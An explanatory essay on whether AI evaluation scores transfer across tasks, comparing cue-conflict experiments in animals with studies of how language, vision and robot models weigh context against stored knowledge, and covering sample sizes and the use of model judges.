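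Still, the third row of the table shows that the tone does not control every shock task. Someone who had run only the original experiments would have expected it to, and would have reported that reliance on light and sound depends on whether the task involves food or shock. Labels such as "summarizing" and "question answering" may be just as misleading about a language model if the two tasks also differ in length, format or the rest of the prompt.

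### Species, training and task

Comparing two species on one task can't show whether their reliance on a cue depends on the task, and neither can comparing two models on one benchmark. Research on food-storing birds shows how easily differences between species can be confused with differences between tasks. *It Began in Ponds and Rivers* (Healy and Patton, 2022) describes experiments in which birds found food at a spot they could recognize by its location or its appearance. When the two cues later disagreed, marsh tits and jays, which store food, relied on location, while blue tits and jackdaws, which don't, showed no preference for either cue.

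Repeated training can apparently produce the preference for place that the first experiments had linked to storing food, so the difference between species may not be fixed. Great tits don't store food either, but they overwhelmingly chose the place after finding food there on ten visits in a row, always under a flap of the same color. They differed from the blue tits in both species and training, so either could explain the result. Giving some great tits one visit and others ten would separate the effect of training from that of species.

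Early experience also affects which cues an animal relies on. Italian and German researchers argued for years over whether homing pigeons navigate mainly by smell or by magnetic information. When researchers in Frankfurt raised pigeons the Italian way, in an open roof loft instead of an enclosed garden loft, the birds relied more on smell. Both sides may therefore have been right about their own birds. Similarly, studies of language models that used edited passages reached opposite conclusions from studies that used newly written ones.

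In *Flower Bats (Glossophaga soricina) and Fruit Bats (Carollia perspicillata)*, Carter, Ratcliffe and Galef (2010) used a design that resembles a conflict test on a model. For ten days, bats could feed at four feeders, each with its own location, shape and scent. One feeder had palatable food, and the other three had the same food made bitter with quinine. Once a bat had chosen the good feeder six times in a row, the researchers removed one type of cue and set the other two against each other. For example, in a test of location against scent, one feeder stood in the old place with the wrong scent, and another had the right scent in the wrong place. None of the feeders had food during the test, so the bats couldn't choose by taste.

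Of 20 flower bats that had to choose between location and another cue, 19 went to the old location first. The scents were kitchen herbs and spices, which might have been too weak, so Carter and colleagues repeated the experiment with flatter shapes and stronger scents. The bats still chose location, although one of the new scents was a compound that occurs in many of the flowers they visit and attracts them even the first time they smell it.

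Nine of ten fruit bats chose the old location first in each test, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of the flower bats. Fruit bats would be expected to rely on location less, because they pick a fruit once, whereas flower bats return to the same flower many times a night. With ten bats per test, the study could have missed a modest difference. Location had also been completely reliable throughout training, so neither species had needed to learn any other cue. In an earlier study that made location unreliable, flower bats did learn to choose by shape, but slowly, taking more than 5,000 trials to reach 85% correct. A preference for one cue in a conflict test therefore doesn't prove that an animal can't use the other.

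Researchers can also test the same individual animals on two tasks, as they do with language models. Harrington and Lambert (2025) did this in *Beyond criterion* with wild striated caracaras, a falcon of the Falkland Islands. The birds learned which of two lids, light blue or dark blue, covered a piece of meat. The researchers then switched which color covered the meat. Among the 18 birds that did both tasks, the slope of a bird's learning curve on the first task was unrelated to its slope on the second (r = −0.08). Because color was the relevant cue in both tasks, this result is about evaluation transfer (whether performance on one task predicts performance on another), not about which cue the birds preferred.

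However, the evidence for a lack of transfer is weak. With 18 birds, the usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.53 to 0.40, so the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The slope also measures fast learning poorly. Testing on the first task ended when a bird chose correctly in 10 of 12 consecutive trials, so a bird that was right almost from the start had few trials, and its learning curve was nearly flat, like that of a bird that learned nothing.

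The pass mark itself caused errors, because birds could reach it by guessing. Of 32 birds, 25 reached it, but only 10 had learning curves that rose more than chance would explain. Another eight were accurate from the start. Harrington and Lambert simulated birds that guessed every time and found that about 10% passed within 25 trials and over 30% within 75, because each new trial gave them another chance at a lucky run. Rerunning a model until it passes also gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

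### When the test is at fault

An animal may also fail a test because of a feature unrelated to the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of a test in which an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows a dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of an object they no longer saw. Later work showed that the dogs had been tracking the container. Tests with several other measures now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

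The measure can also be at fault. In a pool with a hidden platform, the usual signs of learning are a direct path and a short swimming time. Healy and Patton describe frogs that had learned where the platform was but kept to the wall until the last moment, then pushed off toward the platform. Those measures would have suggested that the frogs had learned very little.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss the same error in tests of language models. They distinguish performance, how well a system's behavior meets a standard, from competence, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They use the term auxiliary oversight for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. In one of their examples, researchers tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking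 a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. The question also required judging grammar explicitly, which was not the skill under test.

This error can occur in conflict tests. A condition in which all the sources agree helps detect it, as it did for OLMo2-13B, because a model that fails in that condition has a problem that conflict doesn't explain.

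The opposite error is to credit a success to the wrong cause. Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic, but his owner was unknowingly giving him subtle signs of the right answer. Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in image classifiers that match human accuracy but fail after changes too small for people to notice, because the classifiers rely largely on textures and other surface patterns.

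Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such unintended cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from surface features of the text, mostly counts of words and word pairs. These programs can't reason about law or cause and effect, so any success has to come from patterns in the wording. The researchers scored them with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

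κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected by chance. On a two-option test, 70% accuracy gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The classifiers did well on several benchmarks and no better than chance on others.

Language models don't necessarily use a shortcut just because it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the models' scores on questions the classifiers had answered correctly with their scores on the rest. Some models did better on the first group, as they would if they used the same patterns as the classifiers, but the results were mixed, and the researchers call them inconclusive. Those models may also have done better because questions with telltale wording are simply easier.

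The same check would be useful in conflict experiments where different writers produced the agreeing and contradicting passages. A tester can train a classifier on word counts to tell the two kinds of passage apart. If it succeeds on passages it hasn't seen, the wording is a possible cue, and the tester should have one writer produce both kinds.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

A model's prompt usually states the task, while an animal has to work it out from rewards. Foree and LoLordo's pigeons had no instruction to attend to the light, so the closest equivalent for a model is a difference in reliance that appears when the prompt doesn't mention sources.

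The mismatch can also distort direct comparisons. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

Animal researchers also control most of the relevant training. They can randomly assign similar rats to two kinds of training and attribute a later difference to the training. Someone testing a finished language model can't do this. But a model can start every trial in the same state, so it can go through all the conditions with no memory of the others. A bat learns during the test that the feeders are empty, which limits how many conditions it can complete.

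There is also no reason to expect a model to share an animal's particular preferences. The split between light and sound may depend on the senses and evolutionary history of birds and rats. Animal research is useful to testers mainly for its experimental designs, such as testing each cue alone, setting cues against each other, and changing the training while keeping the cues the same. These designs suit models that combine text with images or control a robot.

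### How much weight each source deserves

In a conflict between two text passages, the tester can usually say only which one the model followed. When both sources give a number, the tester can also calculate how much each one should count. An ideal observer, a hypothetical judge that makes the best possible use of the evidence, weights each source by the inverse of its error variance:

w_image = (1/σ²_image) / (1/σ²_image + 1/σ²_text)

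Here σ is the typical error of a source used alone, and the two weights add to 1. Suppose the image has an error of 1 and the text an error of 2. Their inverse variances are 1 and 1/4, so the image gets a weight of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 and the text gets 0.2. If the image gives an estimate of 50 and the text gives 60, the best estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52. Its typical error is about 0.89, smaller than that of either source. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and that neither source is consistently too high or too low.

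People come close to this rule in some experiments. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites work in which people judged objects by sight and touch together and relied more on touch when the researchers added visual noise. People also tend to trust vision more for where something is and hearing more for when it happened, because the accuracy of each sense depends on the task.

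A good observer's reliance on each source can therefore change with the task. If a model relies on a chart more when comparing two bars than when reading an exact value, it may be better at comparing bars. The tester should measure the model's error with each source alone on both tasks before calling the difference a fault.

### Six models and a ruler

Xie and Alanwar applied the rule to six open models that accept images and text. Each model estimated the position of a red marker on a line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker on a ruled line, at six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position either exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", at six levels of precision. They first measured each model's error with the image alone and with the sentence alone. Then they presented both, usually with positions that differed by 0.05 or 0.10, and calculated from the answers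 how much weight the model had given the image.

This produced 36 combinations of image quality and text precision for each model. In a plot of the observed weights against the ideal ones, a slope of 1 means the model adjusts its weights as much as it should when reliability changes, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust them at all.

The ideal depends on how one interprets the sentence. The simple formula treats the middle of the range as the most likely value. But "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out values outside the range without favoring any inside it, so a sharp image that indicates a value within the range should count for more. Xie and Alanwar calculated slopes for both interpretations. They also ran five of the models without the instruction to combine the two sources.

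| Model | Slope, middle of the range most likely | Slope, all values in the range equally likely | Same, without the instruction to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All six models gave the image more weight when they should have, but increased it by less than the ideal observer would. The stricter interpretation in the third column is better because it matches the sentence. By that standard, the models made between 11% and 82% of the ideal adjustment. Removing the instruction to combine the sources raised three of the slopes by 0.15 to 0.18, so the instruction seems to have moved those models further from the ideal combination. The first four models in the table share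 a Qwen language model, so the six cases are not independent.

An average weight doesn't show whether the model blended the two sources or switched between them. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the middle of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 on the image may therefore mean that the model copied the text on most trials and read only the image on the others. Switching can be less accurate than blending. If two independent sources each have an error of 1, averaging them gives an error of about 0.71, while picking one at random each time leaves it at 1.

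Millière and Rathkopf warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's strategy because people would do it differently. Copying is a fault here because it wastes information the model could use, not because it differs from what people do. A tester should look at the spread of individual answers as well as the average weight, since two clusters would indicate switching and one cluster between the sources would indicate blending.

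Most of the models relied on the image too little. Their average weight on it ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, compared with ideal averages of 0.15 to 0.54. Without the ruled line in the picture, five of the six almost ignored the image, giving it an average weight of at most 0.07 when the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. But when the image was clean and the sentence stated the exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, which was far too high given that the sentence was exact. A single figure for how much a model relies on text over images would not show this reversal.

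### A purple banana and a misleading voice

The second source in the ruler test was a sentence in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar also tested the same six models on conflicts between an image and parametric knowledge. They recolored objects in photographs, turning a banana purple, for example, and asked about the color in two ways. One question named the banana and the other called it "the object". Both questions used the same image, so any difference between the answers came from the name.

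On clear images, naming an object with a typical color lowered by 0.04 to 0.09 the probability that a model reported the color shown. The effect was statistically clear for five of the six models. For things with no typical color, such as cars and cups, naming the object had no effect or a small effect in the opposite direction, so the result can't be due only to the question being longer or more specific. As the researchers removed color from the photographs, the name's relative influence grew in five of the six models, from 6–12% on clear images to 10–36% at the fourth level of fading. An ideal observer would also rely more on the name as the color faded, but the researchers could not say whether the models shifted by the right amount, because their prediction of the ideal answer failed a check on objects with no typical color.

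The models reported the unusual color on 64% to 79% of the clear images, so they mostly followed the image in this test. In the ruler test, the same models often copied the text. Their use of images evidently varied between the two tests, but this isn't task dependence in the strict sense, because the tests differed in both the images and the source that competed with them.

Xie and Alanwar cite VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic speech recordings in which the words contradict the voice. In one, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult." Twelve audio models answered questions about the voice correctly only 6% to 31% of the time and gave the answer suggested by the words 64% of the time. Some of the models' internal activity still contained information about the voice that their answers did not use.

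### Robots that follow instructions in some scenes

A vision-language-action policy is a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 attempts with one such policy, OpenVLA-OFT, in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. LIBERO's task groups differ in how much the instruction adds to what the robot can see.

In LIBERO-Goal, one scene supports ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the robot can infer the usual task from the scene alone. The researchers kept the starting scene but replaced its instruction with that of another task possible there, then checked which task the robot completed.

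OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction, in its original wording, in 97% of attempts in LIBERO-Goal and 0% in LIBERO-Object. In LIBERO-Object it kept doing the scene's usual task nearly every time, even when the instruction named a different object in plain view. These results come from separately trained versions, but a single policy trained on all the task groups gave 98% and 0%, so the training of one particular version can't explain the difference.

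In LIBERO-Object, the policy still succeeded in 97% to 100% of its attempts when gibberish replaced the instruction. Anyone who saw only its near-perfect score under normal conditions would assume that the robot was following instructions, when it was responding to the layout of the table. Swapping the instruction reveals this Clever Hans effect.

In LIBERO-Goal, gibberish or an empty instruction cut completion of the requested task to between 10% and 13%. Without a readable instruction, the policy always did the same default task, so it succeeded only when that task was the one requested. Blurring the cameras also lowered success, from 97% to 11% with the original wording. But a robot needs to see to move its arm, so the blur test can't show whether the robot failed to choose the right task or failed to carry it out. Swapping the instruction avoids this problem because the robot can still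 do either task.

Xie and Alanwar attribute the contrast to what the instruction added during training. In LIBERO-Object, it added no information beyond what was in the scene, so the policy could learn to ignore it. This explanation fits, but it rests on only three groups of tasks, which also differ in other ways. It also doesn't easily account for the third group, LIBERO-Spatial. The goal there is always the same and the instruction again adds nothing, yet OpenVLA-OFT's success with unreadable instructions was only 61% to 64%, well below its result in LIBERO-Object.

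In the same test, a second policy, π0.5, also followed 97% of the swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal but behaved differently in LIBERO-Object. There it carried out the new instruction in 28% of attempts, did the scene's usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. So π0.5 still relied on the instruction to some extent, but the conflict often left it unable to finish either task. A tester who recorded only the 28% success rate could not tell whether a robot preferred the scene or was disrupted by the conflict. How a robot treats a redundant instruction therefore depends on its policy as well as the scenes, just as an animal's choice of cue can depend on its species or training as well as the task.

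### A cue that the robot never learned

To test their explanation, Xie and Alanwar changed the training while keeping the tasks the same, a kind of control that animal researchers have. They trained one copy of the base OpenVLA model further on LIBERO-Goal, with a colored square in the corner of every image. Each of the ten tasks had its own color, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. A second copy received the same training without squares. If policies ignore an instruction whenever the image makes it unnecessary, the first copy should have started to ignore its instructions.

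When the square and the instruction disagreed, the copy trained with squares followed the instruction in 92% of attempts, compared with 93% for the copy that had never seen a square. When the instruction was unreadable, the copy trained with squares did the task that the square indicated only 7% to 8% of the time. The policy had apparently not learned what the colors meant, although they matched the correct task in every training image.

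Xie and Alanwar suggest that the model relied on the instruction because the base model already connected words with actions, so it could fit the new examples without using the square. They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name a word's ink color when the word spells a different color. In the original experiment, naming 100 ink colors took 110.3 seconds instead of 63.3. Children who can't yet read show little of this interference, because it depends on practiced reading.

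In a closer parallel from animal research, Weiss and Panlilio report that rats could overcome their bias toward light or sound if the researchers first trained the weaker cue by itself. The order of learning can therefore decide which of two sufficient cues controls behavior. A rival explanation is that a cue may be too hard to notice. Healy and Patton describe zebrafish that learned colors easily but learned shapes only after the experimenters made the shapes much larger. The colored square covered less than 2% of the image, so the policy may have needed a larger square or more training to learn it.

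An experiment could separate the two explanations by training four copies of the policy. Two would first learn the tasks from the square alone, with the instruction left blank, and then train with both cues. The other two would train with both cues from the start. In each pair, one copy would see a small square and the other a large one. All four should train for the same total number of steps, then be tested with a square and an instruction that indicate different tasks. If the copies that learned the square first follow it whatever its size, the order of learning decides the outcome. If both copies with the large square follow it and both with the small one don't, the original square was probably too hard to notice.

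## Deciding whether a result carries over to another task

The robot policy carried out 97% of swapped instructions in one group of scenes and none in another, although its normal scores were high in both. Someone who has a model's score in one setting and needs its score in another can use the existing score unchanged, reweight it for a different mix of tasks, or evaluate the model again. The choice depends mainly on whether the model relies on its context sources in the same way in both settings.

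### From one score to a decision

Take the travel company whose page misprinted the opening date of the Eiffel Tower. It has tested its assistant on questions to answer from supplied pages, and now also wants the assistant to check pages for errors. It could decide in four steps:

1. List the context sources in both settings, what each one adds, and whether the task calls for using it.
2. Measure reliance on the important sources in both settings, using the same items.
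3. Estimate the difference and its margin of error, and compare them with the largest difference the company can tolerate.
4. Accept, reweight or re-evaluate.

The first step, listing the sources in each task, takes little work and can settle the question. If the new task has a source that the test lacked, such as an image or the assistant's own earlier answers, the old score is no guide to how the model will use it. The list should also record how often the sources agree, because it's hard to tell which one the model used when they do. For a product with a search step, the list should include documents that don't answer the question, which made up about half of the snippets in DRUID.

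In the second step, only the request should change between tasks. The company would alter the page for facts the model knows and remove the page for facts it doesn't know. The company should set its tolerance before seeing the results, based on how serious a wrong answer would be.

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The sources are the same, and the difference in reliance is tolerable even at the edge of its margin of error | The reliance test |
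| Reweight | Reliance differs between kinds of task, but the company knows it for each kind and knows how common each kind will be | The reliance test, and labeling a sample of real requests |
| Re-evaluate | The new setting has an untested source, an untested kind of task, or different facts or documents | New items, reference answers and grading |

Even if a model relies on each context source equally in both tasks, its accuracy may still differ. If the new task also involves arithmetic or much longer responses, the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the sources.

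The reliance test is usually the cheapest part. The instruction test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cost about $15 for 1,000 short calls, averaged over five models. Testing 770 items on two tasks, each with the original page and an altered one, would take 3,080 calls and cost about $46 per model at that price. Longer pages would cost more.

### Reweighting for a different mix of tasks

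Suppose 70% of the company's requests call for the page's answer and 30% for the model's own knowledge. The share of requests on which the model uses the appropriate source is

appropriate use = w × F + (1 − w) × (1 − L)

Here w is the share of requests that call for the page, F is how often the model follows the page when told to, and L is how often it still follows the page when told to use its own knowledge. In the instruction test, F was 100% for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3. L was 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3.

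| Model | Context-only test | Calculation for the new mix | Appropriate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.939 | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.292 | 79% |

The two models would score the same on a context-only test, but they differ by 19 points on this mix. The gap is 3 points if 5% of requests need the model's own knowledge, and 32 points if half do.

The company therefore needs to know what share of its requests call for the page, and it needs a more precise estimate for DeepSeek than for GPT-5.5. If it labels 200 real requests and 140 call for the page, its estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. An error within that margin would shift DeepSeek's result by up to 4.5 points and GPT-5.5's by less than half a point.

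The rates in the formula are uncertain too. DeepSeek's 70.8% probably comes from 89 replies, which gives it a margin of error of about 9 points, or 3 points in the combined figure. A perfect score on 100 items could also come from a model whose true failure rate is up to about 3%.

A reply that doesn't follow the document can still be wrong, since some replies gave neither the document's answer nor the model's stored one. GPT-5.5 gave its stored answer on only about 77 of the 100 questions, and DeepSeek on about 26. Even if both models were perfect on the other 70% of requests, the share of all requests with the intended answer would be closer to 93% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for DeepSeek.

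The model's stored answer may itself be wrong. Without a document, GPT-5.5 was right 62.0% of the time and DeepSeek 39.6%. If each model ignored every false page and was right at that rate on those requests, GPT-5.5 would answer 89% of the company's requests correctly and DeepSeek 82%. Making DeepSeek better at ignoring false pages could therefore recover only a few points. Further improvement would require a model whose stored answers are right more often, or a second page to check against.

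Reweighting also assumes that reliance stays the same within each kind of task, but DeepSeek followed the false sentence about twice as often on obscure subjects as on famous ones. If every other reply counts as appropriate, its combined figure would be 77% for a company whose questions are about obscure subjects and 88% for one whose questions are about famous subjects. The test used single false sentences, mostly about creative works, so the company should re-evaluate if its model will read long retrieved pages about hotels. *CUB* showed that a large gain on constructed sentences can disappear with retrieved ones.

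### How many items a comparison needs

When a tester compares two rates measured on separate sets of n items, the margin of error for a 95% interval on their difference is

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The margin is largest when both rates, p₁ and p₂, are near 50%. Setting it to 0.05 gives

n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770 items per task

| Margin of error on the difference | Items per task, rates near 50% | Items per task, rates near 90% |
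|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 190 | 70 |
| ±5 points | 770 | 280 |
| ±3 points | 2,130 | 770 |

Using the same items on both tasks can reduce these numbers, because items that give the same result on both tasks add no noise to the difference. The number of items then depends on D, the share of items whose result changes, and d, the difference between the two rates:

n = (D − d²) × (1.96 / 0.05)²

If the model follows the page only on the first task for 15% of the items and only on the second for 5%, D is 0.20 and d is 0.10, so about 290 items are enough. If the results on the two tasks are unrelated and both rates are near 50%, D is 0.50 and pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed. Pairing is still worthwhile because it rules out a difference in the facts as the explanation for a difference between the tasks.

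These numbers are for raw rates. Reliance is a difference between two rates, so comparing it across two tasks involves four rates. If the model gives the misprint, say, 2% of the time without the page, the number of separate items needed rises from 770 to about 830. If it gives the tested answer half the time without the page, the number doubles to about 1,540.

Accepting that a score carries over to another task takes more evidence than detecting a large difference. With 100 separate items per task, the margin of error on the difference is 14 points, so a test that finds "no significant difference" could easily have missed a serious one. To accept a score with a tolerance of 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie within 5 points of zero. With 770 separate items per task, the interval is that close to zero only if the measured difference is almost exactly zero.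 If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of meeting this criterion requires about 2,100 separate items per task, or about 840 shared items if the result changes on a fifth of them.

Testing more questions doesn't reduce the variation caused by a task's wording. Mistral-7B's context-only score with plausible contradictions differed by 29 points between two experiments by Sun and colleagues, but the choice of questions accounts for less than 2 points either way in the first experiment. A tester should therefore try several wordings of each task and compare the difference between tasks with the spread across wordings.

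Many published benchmarks don't give readers enough information for this kind of comparison. In a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27.0% chose at least some of their items because those items were easy to obtain. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on it would not predict performance with larger numbers, however many questions it included.

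### When a model grades the answers

A language model did at least some of the grading in 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Grading a response against a reference answer is a context-only task, because the grader should compare the two texts whether or not the reference is true. If the grader relies on its own knowledge instead, its errors look like errors by the model being tested.

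Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of free-text responses to their conflict questions. Two researchers labeled 50 responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the researchers, compared with 0.90 between the researchers themselves.

One disagreement involved the question of whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The supplied passage claimed you usually can, and recommended sanding off the decay and putting a few drops of motor oil on the tooth. The model repeated this advice. The reference answer was "Yes," but GPT-4o, the judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was a mistake because its task was to check for agreement with the reference, though someone testing the safety of medical advice would want that verdict.

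The size of the problem is uncertain. If two graders would agree by chance half the time, kappas of 0.79 and 0.90 correspond to 89.5% and 95% agreement, a difference of about three responses out of 50. Sun and colleagues also chose the judge's prompt for its agreement with people, so a judge given another prompt might agree with them less.

Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be even more biased as judges, and cite GPT-5.2's steep drop on memory-only tasks. But on those tasks GPT-5.2 followed passages it should have ignored, which is the opposite failure. Its 31-point loss on context-only tasks with implausible passages is closer to the toothache case, although they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

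A biased judge can make a model's accuracy appear to depend on the task when it doesn't. Suppose the travel company's assistant is right 80% of the time on both tasks, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad responses on both. The judge accepts 99% of good responses on memory-only tasks, but only 90% on context-only tasks, because some of the good responses there are factually false. The measured scores are then 80% and 73%, and the judge causes the entire 7-point difference. The company could avoid this by having a program check for the exact date, or by grading a sample from each task by hand and comparing the judge's errors on the two.

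### Judges that don't know who is asking

A judge's verdict can also change with the information it has about the user. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where a useful answer depends on the health of the person asking. They sampled 3,580 questions from five benchmark datasets, and GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some questions in more than one category.

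For 1,881 of the questions, they supplied the missing details, such as the user having high blood pressure, as follow-up questions with answers. Graders then chose between responses from two models. The table shows how often each model won between GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who received the details | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini |
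|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Graders only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Graders and both models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The responses were the same in the first two rows, so the change between them comes from the graders. The details made the model judges prefer GPT-4o but had almost no effect on people. People preferred GPT-4o only after the two models had also received the details and written new responses. A tester who used only model judges and saw the ranking reverse would not know how much of the change came from better-adapted responses.

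The reversal is less certain for the human judges because they judged only 100 questions. Without the details, GPT-4o won 33 and Gemini won 40, a gap that chance could easily produce. With the details, GPT-4o won 48 and Gemini won 30. GPT-4o had also chosen which answers to include in the details, which may have favored its own responses.

The details raised agreement among the model judges by 3 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 9 points, but that rise was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models.

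Responses written without the details may also suit some users better than others. A model judge rated GPT-4o's default responses as more relevant for people with Western backgrounds, higher incomes, and young or middle age. On a smaller set of questions, the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. If the pattern is real, a score from a test without the details will predict results better for those users than for others.

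### The case for trusting a broad score

There is evidence that models that do well on one task often do well on others, but not reliably enough to make all this testing unnecessary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations between all 15 pairs of six major benchmarks. On five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models, compared with 66% in an earlier study of 591 models that the paper cites. But the paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge.

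Some of this shared variation reflects model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the main factor in a standard analysis of a large set of public leaderboard results seemed to be a proxy for size. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an approach that did not.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 tasks from psychology. The largest shared factor explained 39% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. With the effect of size removed from every task, the largest factor explained 27%.

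They also tested whether the usual labels for these tasks, such as "working memory" and "cognitive control", help predict scores. For model families left out of the analysis, they predicted each task's score from the general factor alone, then added scores on other tasks with the same label as predictors. Using the labels reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. About 15% of random groupings of the tasks did at least as well. In simulations where the labels mattered as much as they seem to for people, the labels nearly always beat at least 95% of random groupings, so the test would probably have detected an effect that strong.

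Models can share a broad pattern with people and still make different errors. In one task from Hou and colleagues, people and models had to report whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. Both wrongly reported a match more often when the letter matched one at a different distance. But models also did so for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. In another task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet on their answers. A follow-up test suggested that many were favoring a response label rather than expressing confidence. The study included no closed models, so these patterns may not hold for the systems that many companies use.

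Task labels were a better guide to which results carry over in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested 45 models that read images of documents. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 once the analysis controlled for each model's general ability. The remaining correlation averaged 0.38 for tasks in the same capability family and 0.07 for tasks in different ones. Only seven pairs of tasks shared a family, but the difference was statistically significant. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that clustering and classification tasks, which people often treat as similar, depend on different underlying skills. That claim is hard to check because the passage still has the placeholders "X and Y" where it should name two other tasks.

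In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue for evaluating artificial awareness through a profile of several abilities, which can predict performance in a particular domain. Similarly, a profile of the model's reliance on each source would serve the travel company better than an average, because it could help predict performance in the company's own domain.

### Tests of long inputs

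A common test of long-input performance hides a fact, the "needle", in a long text and asks the model to find it. *HELMET* (2024) tested 59 models and found that needle tests did not reliably predict performance on more realistic tasks. Scores across its seven task categories also correlated only weakly with each other. Its RAG tasks predicted the other results better than needle tests did, so it recommends them for quick checks during development.

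*MMLongBench* (2025) found much the same for 46 models that take images and text, at input lengths of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It counted correlations below 0.8 as weak, but one of 0.75 would still be useful for drawing up a shortlist. The simplest needle tests tended to predict other tasks better than the hardest ones, which nearly all the models failed.

By contrast, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found that *HELMET* scores correlated closely with two other measures of long-input performance, one of them made up of needle tests. It studied weak models early in training and left out the tasks that required long responses. The two findings are compatible. Most models in the *HELMET* study had perfect needle scores, so those scores couldn't distinguish between them. Models early in training may still differ in whether they can find the needle.

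### How rankings can agree when source use differs

A correlation depends on which models the tester includes. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the task, with the two unrelated to each other. The correlation between two tasks is then

r = (variance of general ability) / (variance of general ability + variance of specific skill)

If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and specific skill has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation r is 400/500, or 0.80. Among models of similar strength, the standard deviation of general ability may be only 5 points, which makes r 25/125, or 0.20. A company choosing between two leading models is usually in the second situation, even if the published correlation came from models ranging from very small to very large.

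Correlations also depend on whether the sources agree. When the passage and the model's memory give the same answer, a model that uses either one gets credit, so capable models do well on both tasks. In the scores from Sun and colleagues for five open models, the rank correlation between context-only and memory-only accuracy was 0.8 when the passages agreed with the models' stored answers and −0.3 when they plausibly contradicted them. Five models, each tested on different questions, are too few for a general estimate, but a tester who saw only the 0.8 would expect the two rankings to be similar under conflict too.

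Even a perfect correlation between models' scores on two tasks shows only that the models rank in the same order on both. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one task and 60%, 50% and 40% on another, the ranking is unchanged, but the best model gets four times as many answers wrong on the second task. The ranking is enough for choosing among the models, but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

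The travel company could use broad scores to pick three or four candidates and then run the reliance test on those. It should include the memory-only task even if most requests require the page. In the instruction test, all five models scored the same on the context-only task, but their scores differed by as much as 65 points on the memory-only task.
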